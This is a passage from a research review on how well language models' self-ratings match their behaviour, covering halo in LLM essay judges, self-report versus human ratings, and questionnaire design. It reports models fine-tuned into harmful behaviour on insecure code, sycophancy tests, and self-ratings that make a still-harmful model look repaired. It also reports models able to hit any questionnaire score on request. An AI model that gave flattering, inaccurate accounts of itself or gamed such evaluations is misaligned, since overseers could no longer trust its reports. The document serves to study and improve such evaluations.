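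If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two ratings, the bias score is usually

$$\frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)},$$

where $k$ is +1 or −1, so that a change in the expected direction counts as positive. The average score for halo across 20 models was 0.34. It ranged from 0.14 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, and GPT-4o scored 0.33. A program that chose answers at random scored −0.02, so chance doesn't explain the result.

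The size of the score is harder to interpret. A one-point change from 6 to 7 gives 0.14, while one from 1 to 2 gives 0.50, so a model that generally gives low ratings can appear more biased than one that gives high ratings. It is also difficult to find a positive attribute that is completely irrelevant. For example, a manager who learns that an employee is well organised may be right to expect better reports from them.

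The 20 models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The models also rated people and situations in a scenario, not themselves. To test self-ratings, researchers could tell a model that users had praised its politeness and then ask how accurate it is at arithmetic. They would need to compare the result with the effect of praising its arithmetic, since a model that takes any feedback into account should respond much more to praise for the skill it is rating.

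### Scoring essays one criterion at a time

The most direct comparison of halo in joint and separate ratings comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays by Brazilian students. Each model gave each essay five scores, one for each skill that Brazil's national secondary school exam assesses. Because the models rated essays rather than themselves, the scores show how models apply several criteria to one text, but not whether models have a general impression of themselves.

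#### Residual halo

To allow for true halo, Sunkavalli first fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality $\theta_n$, the judge's severity $\alpha_j$ and the difficulty of the criterion $\delta_d$. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of score category $k$, $P_{k-1}$ is that of the category below, and $\tau_k$ adjusts for the step between them. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one, in standardised form. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. If a judge scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted and also tends to score its argument higher than predicted, the residual halo is positive.

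It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Every judge's five scores therefore had something in common beyond the essay quality the whole panel agreed on and the judge's usual severity.

That common part is not always an error, since a judge may notice a real strength that the others missed and that affects several criteria. The measure can also be too low, because an impression that all the judges share becomes part of the estimated quality $\theta_n$. Shared impressions are a realistic concern with language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that, on criteria with ordered levels, model judges agreed with each other more than with human ratings.

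#### Comparison with trained people

Sunkavalli's planned comparison used trained people who had marked English essays, but these were different essays from the ones the models scored, and the criteria were different too. The people's average residual halo was 0.15, lower than the models'. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and analysed all the raters together. In this analysis, the models showed less halo than the people.

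| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | The two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model exceeded the person with the higher residual halo in either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people, but considers the question unresolved. Sunkavalli did not originally plan the new check and acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted it.

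The comparison also depends heavily on which raters the statistical model uses to estimate essay quality. The same people's scores had residual halos of 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only people, but 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the language models.

The number of raters can change the correlation between a rater's residuals even when the halo is the same. As a simplified example, suppose each rater has a personal overall view of an essay with a variance of 1, and random variation adds a variance of 2 to each criterion score. With a large panel, the estimated quality is close to the consensus, so a rater's residuals contain the whole personal view and correlate at 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. With only two raters, the estimated quality lies halfway between them, so only half the variance of their personal views remains in the residuals. The correlation then falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.20,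 ignoring error in the estimate of quality.

Combining ratings from 11 language models with those from two people may also pull the estimated quality towards the models' shared view. The people would then appear to differ from the consensus on every criterion at once, which would raise their residual halo. This could explain some of the difference between people and models in the table, so the figures do not show that models have less halo either.

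#### One call per criterion

Sunkavalli tested whether asking for the scores separately reduces halo by having six of the cheaper models rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Sunkavalli measured the correlations directly, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked only whether each performance rating stayed the same.

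Producing all five scores in one reply therefore seems to cause about half the residual halo in these models. The model may copy from one score to the next, or it may happen to read an essay favourably in one run and let that reading affect all five scores. Separate calls prevent both, but the model can still form a similar overall view of the same essay each time, which may explain much of the remaining 0.16. The test was small, came after the planned study, and did not include the larger models.

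Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge texts on one criterion at a time and then on all the criteria together, and compared their verdicts with human ratings on nine sets of texts. Judging the criteria together changed individual results but not the main conclusions about how the judges compared in accuracy or how often they made the same mistakes. Scoring grammar and argument in separate calls can make the two scores less dependent on each other, but a model that consistently misjudges grammar will still give the wrong grammar score.

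## Comparing models' self-ratings with their behaviour

A model's self-ratings can distinguish honesty from patience and still be wrong about both, so researchers have to compare the ratings with the model's behaviour to find out whether they are accurate. Psychologists who study people often rely on friends' opinions instead, but samples of a language model's behaviour are easy to collect because researchers can run the same prompt as many times as they like.

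### Overall character and specific traits

A model's self-ratings can be accurate about its overall character, its particular strengths and faults, or both. A halo effect can hide the particular strengths and faults while leaving the ratings accurate about overall character, as these four invented models illustrate. All scores run from 1 to 7.

| Model | Self-rated honesty | Self-rated caution | Honesty in tests | Caution in tests |
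|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each model gives itself the same rating for both traits, equal to the average of its two test scores. The ratings therefore match each model's overall character exactly, but they don't show that A and C are more honest than cautious, or that B and D are more cautious than honest.

A researcher who checked one trait at a time would miss the problem. Self-rated honesty correlates at 0.89 with tested honesty, and self-rated caution at 0.80 with tested caution, but both correlations come entirely from overall character. To check the specific ratings, the researcher has to remove each model's average and each trait's average. If $x_{ij}$ is the self-rating of model $i$ on trait $j$, the specific part is

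$$x_{ij} - \bar x_{i\cdot} - \bar x_{\cdot j} + \bar x,$$

where $\bar x_{i\cdot}$ is the model's average over all traits, $\bar x_{\cdot j}$ is the trait's average over all models, and $\bar x$ is the average of everything. The same calculation gives the specific part of the test scores. In this example, the specific part is 0 for every self-rating but +1 or −1 for every test score. The general impression is therefore valid, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, while the specific ratings have no validity of their own.

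### Five scales and 151 raters

Contreras compared the self-reports of 25 models from 17 developers with their behaviour on several separate traits. The questionnaire had 300 items in 12 groups, covering tendencies such as refusing requests, apologising and adding unrequested detail. Of these items, 240 were direct statements and 60 were short scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses. After factor analysis, 100 of the direct statements remained, on five scales.

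One of these scales, Responsiveness, draws on 11 of the 12 groups, and Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. It could well contain a general impression, but one overall evaluation clearly did not dominate the differences between models. Responsiveness accounted for only 8.0% of the variance in the 240 statements, barely more than the next factor's 7.8%, and the factors correlated with each other at no more than 0.38.

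The five factors were almost the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15, with a similarity of at least 0.957 on an index where 1 means identical loadings. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the models' answers were stable but doesn't show whether other models would produce the same factors.

Response bias probably affects the scales, as it did in most of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested. Agreeing with a statement lowers the score on the Responsiveness and Deference scales and raises it on the Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity scales, so a habit of choosing high numbers would shift the scores in those directions. The three largest correlations between the models' scores all have the sign that this predicts: 0.43 between Responsiveness and Deference, −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and −0.64 between Deference and Guardedness. Guardedness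 looks nearly independent of the other traits in the factor analysis, where its correlations are at most 0.09, but not in the models' scores.

Gemma 3 27B's answers, for example, averaged about 4.5 out of 5 on the Responsiveness statements, which include one about giving the shortest adequate answer, and 4.35 on the Verbosity statements, which include one about giving more background than the user asked for. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the consistency of the scales.

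All the models also seem to describe themselves in a similarly favourable way. Every model scored below 2 out of 5 on Deference, which means it averaged more than 4 on statements about giving balanced assessments, admitting errors directly and matching the length of a reply to the question. Most of these statements are flattering, although some may also be true.

#### Ratings of behaviour

Contreras sampled the models' behaviour with 20 everyday prompts, four for each scale. One was a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can answer briefly or at length. In another, a user planned to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, and the model could object or go along with it. Each model answered each prompt five times, which produced 2,500 responses.

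A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. On Guardedness, for example, they rated whether the model "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also rated the responses, except those from their own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | A high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
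|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Withholds its own judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses or is cautious | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds background and disclaimers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports predicted neither set of ratings well. Guardedness is the clearest example because people and judges agreed on it most. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

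After a correction for unreliability in both measures, the correlations for the four scales other than Verbosity still lay between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the weak results. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single scale is imprecise, but the average correlation with human ratings has an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate relationship overall.

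Verbosity is an apparent exception, with a correlation that rises from 0.40 to 0.71 after the correction. More than half of the uncorrected correlation comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which rated itself 3.72 standard deviations less verbose than average and which people also rated well below average. Models' self-ratings of verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12), whereas people's ratings predicted it moderately well (0.44).

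The prompts may have given some traits little chance to appear. Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.35 on the four prompts designed for Guardedness, but at −0.42 on the four designed for Responsiveness. Contreras advises against relying on either figure, because each model had only six to nine ratings on these prompts.

The two kinds of self-report did not agree with each other either. Models' scores from rating statements and their scores from choosing responses to the scenarios had an average correlation of −0.07 for the same groups of tendencies. A model that ranks high on caution in one format, for example, may therefore rank low in the other. This makes it less surprising that the statement ratings did not predict how models replied to ordinary users.

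An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for Guardedness. That version combined items that pointed in opposite directions, and the correlation disappeared after Contreras corrected the scoring.

### Reliable scores that miss behaviour

The five scales all had a high Cronbach's alpha, and the models' scores barely changed between runs. To see how such reliable scores can have so little to do with behaviour, divide a scale score into three unrelated parts:

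$$x = v + u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $v$ reflects how the model behaves, $u$ is stable but unrelated to behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reliability of the score and its correlation with a perfect measure of the behaviour are

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}, \qquad \text{validity} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}}.$$

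Suppose $v$ accounts for 5% of the variance, $u$ for 92% and noise for 3%. The reliability is 0.97, but the validity is only √0.05, or 0.22. If the human ratings of behaviour have a reliability of 0.47, as they did for Responsiveness, the expected correlation falls to 0.22 × √0.47, or about 0.15. This is close to the actual correlation of 0.18.

The term $u$ includes response bias, any self-description a model learned in training, and any general impression that has no basis in behaviour. Asking each question 30 times reduces only $\varepsilon$.

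### An impression that judges may share

On Responsiveness, models' self-reports matched ratings by model judges (0.53) much better than ratings by people (0.18). A developer who checked only against model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the match between the judges' ratings and the models' self-ratings, because controlling for them raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.67. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the rated models the same standard for how a helpful assistant sounds.

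However, the evidence for it is weak. If a single quality lay behind the self-reports, the judges' ratings and people's ratings, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The actual correlation was 0.18, but the gap could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but would not have been after a correction for testing five scales.

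### Questionnaires written for people

Training can make a model's answers more coherent without making them better predictors of its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained only to continue text with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. All 12 completed a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals.

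Before the assistant training, self-regulation scores were clearly related to only two of the Big Five traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Afterwards, models that rated themselves higher on self-regulation also rated themselves as more conscientious, open, agreeable and extraverted, and less neurotic. Han and colleagues note that most of these relationships match those in people. A general impression would also produce them, since all five are in the flattering direction. A habit of choosing high numbers is a less likely cause because it would not easily lower the neuroticism score.

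The researchers then gave 12 assistant models tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer. In the risk task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some cards carried penalties.

About 24% of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of these ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of relationships ran in the predicted direction. Matching the research on people is a demanding standard, because a model's agreeableness score might predict something useful even if it doesn't predict what agreeableness predicts in people. But someone would have to find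 out what the score predicts before anyone could use it.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to take on an agreeable personality. This greatly increased the models' agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. A higher questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence that an instruction has changed a model's behaviour as intended.

#### Judging replies to real questions

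In *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced general statements with replies to real questions. In one item, a user asks what to do about a wedding if the groom's father is dying, and the model rates how closely a suggested reply matches its own thoughts. The researchers used data from 46 people to determine which values and personality traits each reply expressed.

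Choi and colleagues found that ten models described their values fairly similarly on two kinds of questionnaire. They ranked ten values by each model's scores on each kind. When one of the two was a standard 40-item values questionnaire, the rankings correlated at 0.61 on average. The average for the Big Five was only 0.26, although a ranking of five traits is a rough measure. Benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare ranked near the top on both kinds of values questionnaire, which Choi and colleagues suggest may be a result of training.

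Items about the same value correlated at 0.44 and 0.49 on two standard questionnaires, but at only 0.22 when models judged replies to real questions. Choi and colleagues argue that models recognise what a standard questionnaire measures and give the answers that seem expected. The wording could also explain much of the difference, because standard questionnaires have several similarly worded items for each value, while a real reply usually expresses more than one value. For the Big Five, answers to the 44-item questionnaire were only slightly more consistent than judgements of real replies (0.35 against 0.31).

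These judgements are closer to ordinary use than ratings of a statement about getting nervous easily, but they are still self-reports, and a model that prefers a considerate reply may not write one.

### When earlier answers remain in view

Questions about a specific task can predict behaviour better than questions about broad traits, at least when the model can still see its answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, models answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations. Broad traits such as agreeableness also predict particular actions only weakly, even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with questions about the task itself. A typical item was about whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game, whereas a Big Five item would be about whether it was cautious.

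The researchers gave each model about 54 versions of each task, with different settings and instructions, and calculated the correlations between self-reports and behaviour within each model. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports predicted behaviour well on honesty (0.67), moderately on sycophancy (0.47) and weakly on the card game (0.22). Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour on these tasks (0.07 or less).

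If the answers had reflected only an overall evaluation, specific questions should have had no such advantage. But the result may be due more to the effect of answering than to self-knowledge. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. A model that has just said it intends to play carefully may then play carefully because the statement is still in its context.

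Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes this influence. The relationship between self-ratings and behaviour then largely disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias, where training seems to fix the behaviour more firmly. Models' sycophantic behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so no earlier self-report could have predicted it well.

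For implicit bias, the surviving relationship was the opposite of what the answers suggest. In the shared conversations, the correlation was −0.59, so a model made more stereotyped associations when it reported a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. A developer who gives a chatbot a personality can therefore get a stable self-description that is a poor guide to how the chatbot will behave.

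### Models trained into and out of harmful behaviour

The best evidence that self-ratings can reflect behaviour comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse. Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, this gave 15 variants. The table shows their average self-ratings, from 0 (the good end of each pair) to 1 (the bad end).

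| Pair | Original | After harmful training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned or misaligned | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Good or evil | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Harmless or harmful | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Helpful or unhelpful | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Honest or dishonest | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Trusted or feared | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Across the 15 variants, average self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' replies. The self-ratings therefore contained information about the models' overall character.

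The ratings on all six pairs moved together. This could reflect a general impression, or it could reflect true halo, since the models became broadly harmful. It could also reflect overlap in meaning, because a harmful model is almost by definition not good, and few people would call it aligned.

Random answers could have contributed too. A model that chose between the two words at random would average 0.5 on every pair, and the models averaged 0.53 after harmful training. The models trained on insecure code often returned irrelevant text, and the researchers scored unclear answers to some questions as 0.5. But randomness can't explain all the ratings, because the full-size trivia model rated itself 0.89 on the scale from helpful to unhelpful.

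The trivia models may have rated themselves worse because they were trained to answer questions wrongly, rather than because of self-knowledge. For a model that had always called itself helpful, the wrong answer was "unhelpful". The models trained on code are a better test because their training did not teach them to answer questions falsely. Their self-ratings also got worse, but less so, with an average of 0.38.

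#### Differences the self-ratings missed

A high correlation across all 15 variants can hide mistakes within smaller groups. Among the three models trained on insecure code, the mini version was the most harmful (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) but rated itself least harshly (0.28). Among the six retrained models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and harmfulness, calculated from the published averages, was only about 0.4. Much of the 0.79 correlation therefore comes from the large differences between original, harmful and retrained models.

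Retraining also improved some models' self-descriptions far more than their behaviour. In the nano trivia model, the average self-rating fell from 0.65 to 0.14, reversing about 90% of its earlier rise. Harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, reversing about 20% of its rise. A safety team relying on the self-ratings would have thought this model was almost repaired.

The two measures are not quite comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model could have improved in most of its replies and still produced a very harmful one. But safety assessors have to find such replies too, and the favourable self-ratings did not indicate them.

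#### Signs of specific information

The self-ratings varied somewhat between traits. At all three sizes, the trivia models rated themselves worse on helpfulness than on goodness, by 0.19 to 0.33. The code models rated themselves worse on goodness than on helpfulness, by 0.08 to 0.25. If a single impression had moved each rating by a fixed proportion, the same trait would have been rated worse after both kinds of training.

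Wrong trivia answers are unhelpful, so part of this difference may be accurate. Confirming that would require separate tests of helpfulness and good intentions. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models to choose between good and bad actions in hypothetical situations, but these answers are also self-reports. They sometimes differed sharply from the direct self-ratings. For example, the full-size code model chose the bad action only 13% of the time but rated itself at 0.51 on the six pairs.

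#### Summary ratings and moral questions

Vaugrante and colleagues also measured six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The models completed a standard 36-statement questionnaire and separately rated themselves on each value, for example on care versus harm. Scores ran from −0.5 (support for the value) to 0.5 (support for its opposite).

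After harmful training, the summary ratings moved away from five of the six values, but the average for authority versus subversion stayed at −0.03. A general impression could explain the exception, because neither authority nor subversion is clearly the good choice. Random answers could also explain it, because they would pull the other five ratings towards 0 and the authority rating was already near 0. For the full-size trivia model, an unfavourable impression is the better explanation, because its ratings on the five values went past 0 to between 0.20 and 0.26.

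A model's summary rating of its moral character did not reliably predict its answers to the 36 statements about specific moral questions, even though both were self-reports. In the models trained on insecure code, the average summary rating moved away from the values, from −0.32 to −0.03, while the average questionnaire score moved towards them, from −0.17 to −0.29. These models' questionnaire scores also became more alike across the six values, which could mean that the models chose higher numbers for every statement. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to ambiguous statements.

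### Large and small differences between models

The correlation may have been strong in the GPT-4.1 variants and weak in Contreras's 25 models partly because the GPT-4.1 variants differed more from one another. They ranged from almost harmless to extremely harmful, whereas Contreras compared ordinary chatbots, whose developers had all tried to make them helpful and safe.

A correlation shrinks when the cases become more alike. If the standard deviation of behaviour falls to a fraction $u$ of its former size, and the relationship between behaviour and self-rating stays the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

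$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

If ordinary chatbots varied in harmfulness a quarter as much as the GPT-4.1 variants, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to 0.31. Self-ratings could then show that training had badly damaged a model, but they would be a poor way to choose between two normal models.

This explanation works better for overall character than for specific traits. The 25 chatbots differed enough on Guardedness for people and model judges to agree at 0.63, but the chatbots' self-ratings correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings.

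## Designing a questionnaire that separates impression from information

A well-designed questionnaire can help show whether errors in a model's self-ratings come from a general impression, a tendency to choose high numbers or something else, though it can't make the ratings accurate. Each design choice helps test only some of these explanations, and most make the study longer or the scales less reliable.

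### Asking about behaviour

A model can answer "I am honest" from an overall impression alone. The more specific item "I tell users when I have not checked a source" describes behavior that a researcher can look for in transcripts, and it overlaps less in meaning with items about patience or skill.

It is also best to avoid similar wording across scales. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that such wording was one reason two of the work-performance scales merged in their survey of simulated employees.

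Specific items alone are not enough. Contreras used statements about particular chatbot habits, and most of the resulting scales still failed to predict behaviour. Each specific item also captures less of a trait than a general one does, so a researcher needs several to represent a trait as broad as honesty.

### Neutral wording

The formula for a single answer includes the term $e_j g_i$, the item's evaluative loading times the respondent's impression. This term is zero if agreeing with the item sounds neither good nor bad.

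In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) tested neutral wording on people. They first analysed three Big Five questionnaires and found that a single general factor related to social desirability accounted for almost all the variance that the five traits shared. In a second study, they rephrased the items of one questionnaire, making them much less socially desirable, and the new items still produced five factors. People low in social desirability answered the original and neutral items in much the same way, but the difference was larger for people high in it.

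The formula predicts this last result. If rewriting lowers an item's evaluative loading from 1 to 0.2, the answer falls by 0.8 for someone with an impression of 1 but stays the same for someone with an impression of 0. If the rewriting had mainly changed which trait the items described, both groups' answers should have changed.

Rewriting items in more neutral language doesn't require experts. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, had 70 students rewrite ten items each in 15 minutes. The instructions gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". The researchers selected the more neutral rewrites, then had 127 people describe themselves with both the original and rewritten items.

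| Measure | Original items | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the five scales | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Average correlation with a self-deception scale | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Cronbach's alpha, lowest to highest scale | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The neutral scales were less reliable, which lowers correlations by itself. But the average alpha fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. That would reduce a correlation of 0.27 to about 0.23, so most of the drop to 0.09 must have another cause. Neutral wording did not help with every trait. The correlation between emotional stability and self-deception rose from 0.58 to 0.66 after the rewriting. Rewriting can also change an item's meaning, since a person may need to help others without loving it.

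In *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, Bäckström and Björklund (2016) found a robust general factor with a standard questionnaire and an unreliable one with neutrally worded items. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the general factor returned. This is good evidence that evaluative wording causes much of the general factor in people's answers, but it doesn't show whether favourable self-descriptions are inaccurate.

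All these studies involved people, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with language models. The 2013 study suggests a quick way to find items that need rewriting. In one questionnaire, items with higher average answers tended to correlate more strongly with two measures of social desirability (0.37 and 0.31 across items). An item that nearly every model agrees with is therefore suspect, although it may be true of nearly every model.

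### Balancing tone and keying

Some behaviours, such as deceiving users, are hard to describe neutrally. Peabody's design allows loaded wording but balances it by including a good-sounding and a bad-sounding item at each end of the trait. Bäckström and Björklund note that it has been difficult to find both positive and negative terms for the same trait. Whole statements give a writer more options than single adjectives, as in this invented set on how directly a model disagrees with users.

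| Statement | Behaviour | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| I tell users plainly when I think they are wrong | Direct | Favourable |
| I contradict users bluntly | Direct | Unfavourable |
| I leave users room to reach their own conclusions | Indirect | Favourable |
| I dodge telling users that they are wrong | Indirect | Unfavourable |

The statements may describe slightly different behaviours. A model could leave users room to reach their own conclusions and still tell them plainly that they are wrong. Before using the set, a researcher should have people rate how direct and how favourable each statement sounds.

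Two of the four statements are reverse-keyed, so the set also separates the trait from directional response bias. Without this balance, the choice of items can determine the result. Meyer and colleagues calculated two profiles of each model, one from its answers to forward-keyed items and one from its answers to reverse-keyed items. Their measure of the bias separating the two profiles was 0.09 for the average person, and it averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open models.

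Reverse keying has a small drawback. Scales with more reverse-keyed items were somewhat less consistent when people answered them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models also reproduced people's answers slightly less well on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones.

### Reversing the scale on half the items

Writing good reverse-keyed items takes work. Meyer and colleagues propose instead leaving the items alone and reversing the response scale on half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree", but they have not tested this.

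Suppose $T$ is the trait and general impression combined, and $h$ is a preference for high numbers. After the researcher converts answers back to degrees of agreement, an answer on the usual scale contains $T + h$ and one on the reversed scale contains $T - h$. With equal numbers of both, the preference cancels out of the average. If the researcher reverses the scale on every item, every answer contains $T - h$, so the items still correlate because they share $h$. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, reversing every scale did not solve the problem.

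Reversing half the scales works only if the model prefers certain numbers or positions. A preference for the word "agree" would remain in every answer, and only reverse-keyed items would reveal it. Models may also misread a reversed scale. In earlier work that Kreutner and colleagues summarise, 50% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's remained fully stable when researchers reversed the answer options. A strong preference for certain numbers could produce the same instability, so these figures don't show how often the models misread the scale.

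### Separate contexts, random order and forced choice

Asking each item in a separate context prevents copying between answers, and roughly halved the residual halo in Sunkavalli's essay scores. It takes more computing than a single prompt, though. With Llama 3.3 70B, Kreutner and colleagues' full survey took 1 hour 35 minutes with all the questions in one prompt and 3 hours 22 minutes with separate prompts. Asking the questions one after another in the same conversation took 9 hours 29 minutes.

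Splitting a questionnaire can also change the scores. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided their survey into 12 calls, average scores shifted by as much as 1.26 standard deviations in Llama 4 Maverick. They interpret such shifts as a loss of consistency in the simulated employee, but scores could also shift because the model has fewer earlier answers to copy. The safest design presents the items both separately and together and compares the correlations. When items are presented together, each run needs a new random order so that no item always follows a flattering one.

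Forced choice between equally desirable statements removes most of the effect of an instruction to look good, at some cost in accuracy. It also creates a problem for anyone looking for halo. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* warns against simply counting how often a respondent chooses each trait, because Okada and his co-authors point out that the counts must add up to a fixed total. If $k$ trait scores have equal variances and always add up to the same number, their average correlation must be

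$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1},$$

which is −0.25 for five traits, however strong the halo. Item response models of the kind that Okada and colleagues used avoid this constraint. Even so, forced choice is better for finding a model's relative strengths than for measuring its general impression, so it should supplement ordinary ratings instead of replacing them.

### New items for models that know the old ones

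Models have probably read many discussions of popular questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for three kinds of knowledge about four questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits.

The researchers tested whether models remembered the items. Models rarely reproduced an item word for word when given its number, partly because some paraphrased it or refused. When the researchers hid an item's key word, models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

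The second was knowledge of the scoring. Models almost always identified the trait an item measured, with an average F1 score of 0.95 (1 means no missed or false matches). When they were asked how many points each answer would earn, including on reverse-keyed items, they were off by an average of 0.33 points, and GPT-5 by only 0.02.

In one experiment, researchers gave models an item and a target score and told them to choose an answer that would earn that score. The average error was 0.44 points across models and 0.11 for GPT-5. A capable model can therefore produce almost any profile on request. The experiment did not test whether it adjusts its answers without such a request.

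A model that understands English can tell that "I worry a lot" concerns neuroticism even if it has never seen the questionnaire, so not all of this knowledge comes from memory. The study did not include newly written items for comparison, so it can't show how much new wording would help. But it found stronger contamination for the widely used Big Five and values questionnaires than for the other two, which suggests that familiarity matters.

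Writing new items may have only a limited effect on halo. Paraphrasing the items in Salecha and colleagues' study did not stop GPT-4 from describing itself more favourably. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, models recalled at most 4.7% of the survey items word for word, and recall was unrelated to how closely their answers resembled people's. A stronger reason to write new items is that they can describe what language models do. However, the researcher can then no longer compare the answers with decades of human data and has to check from scratch what the items measure.

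### Ratings by other observers

Observer ratings provide evidence beyond the model's own questionnaire answers. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had GPT-4o play 100 characters with assigned Big Five profiles. For each character, GPT-4o also played 15 friends, relatives and colleagues, who each had five conversations with the character and then rated its personality.

The characters' self-reports correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with their assigned profiles, but they matched less well with the ratings people gave the characters based on the conversations.

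| Trait | Self-reports and people | Model observers and people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The self-reports mostly repeated the instructions. For openness, they even ranked the characters in roughly the opposite order from people who read the conversations, although there were few human ratings.

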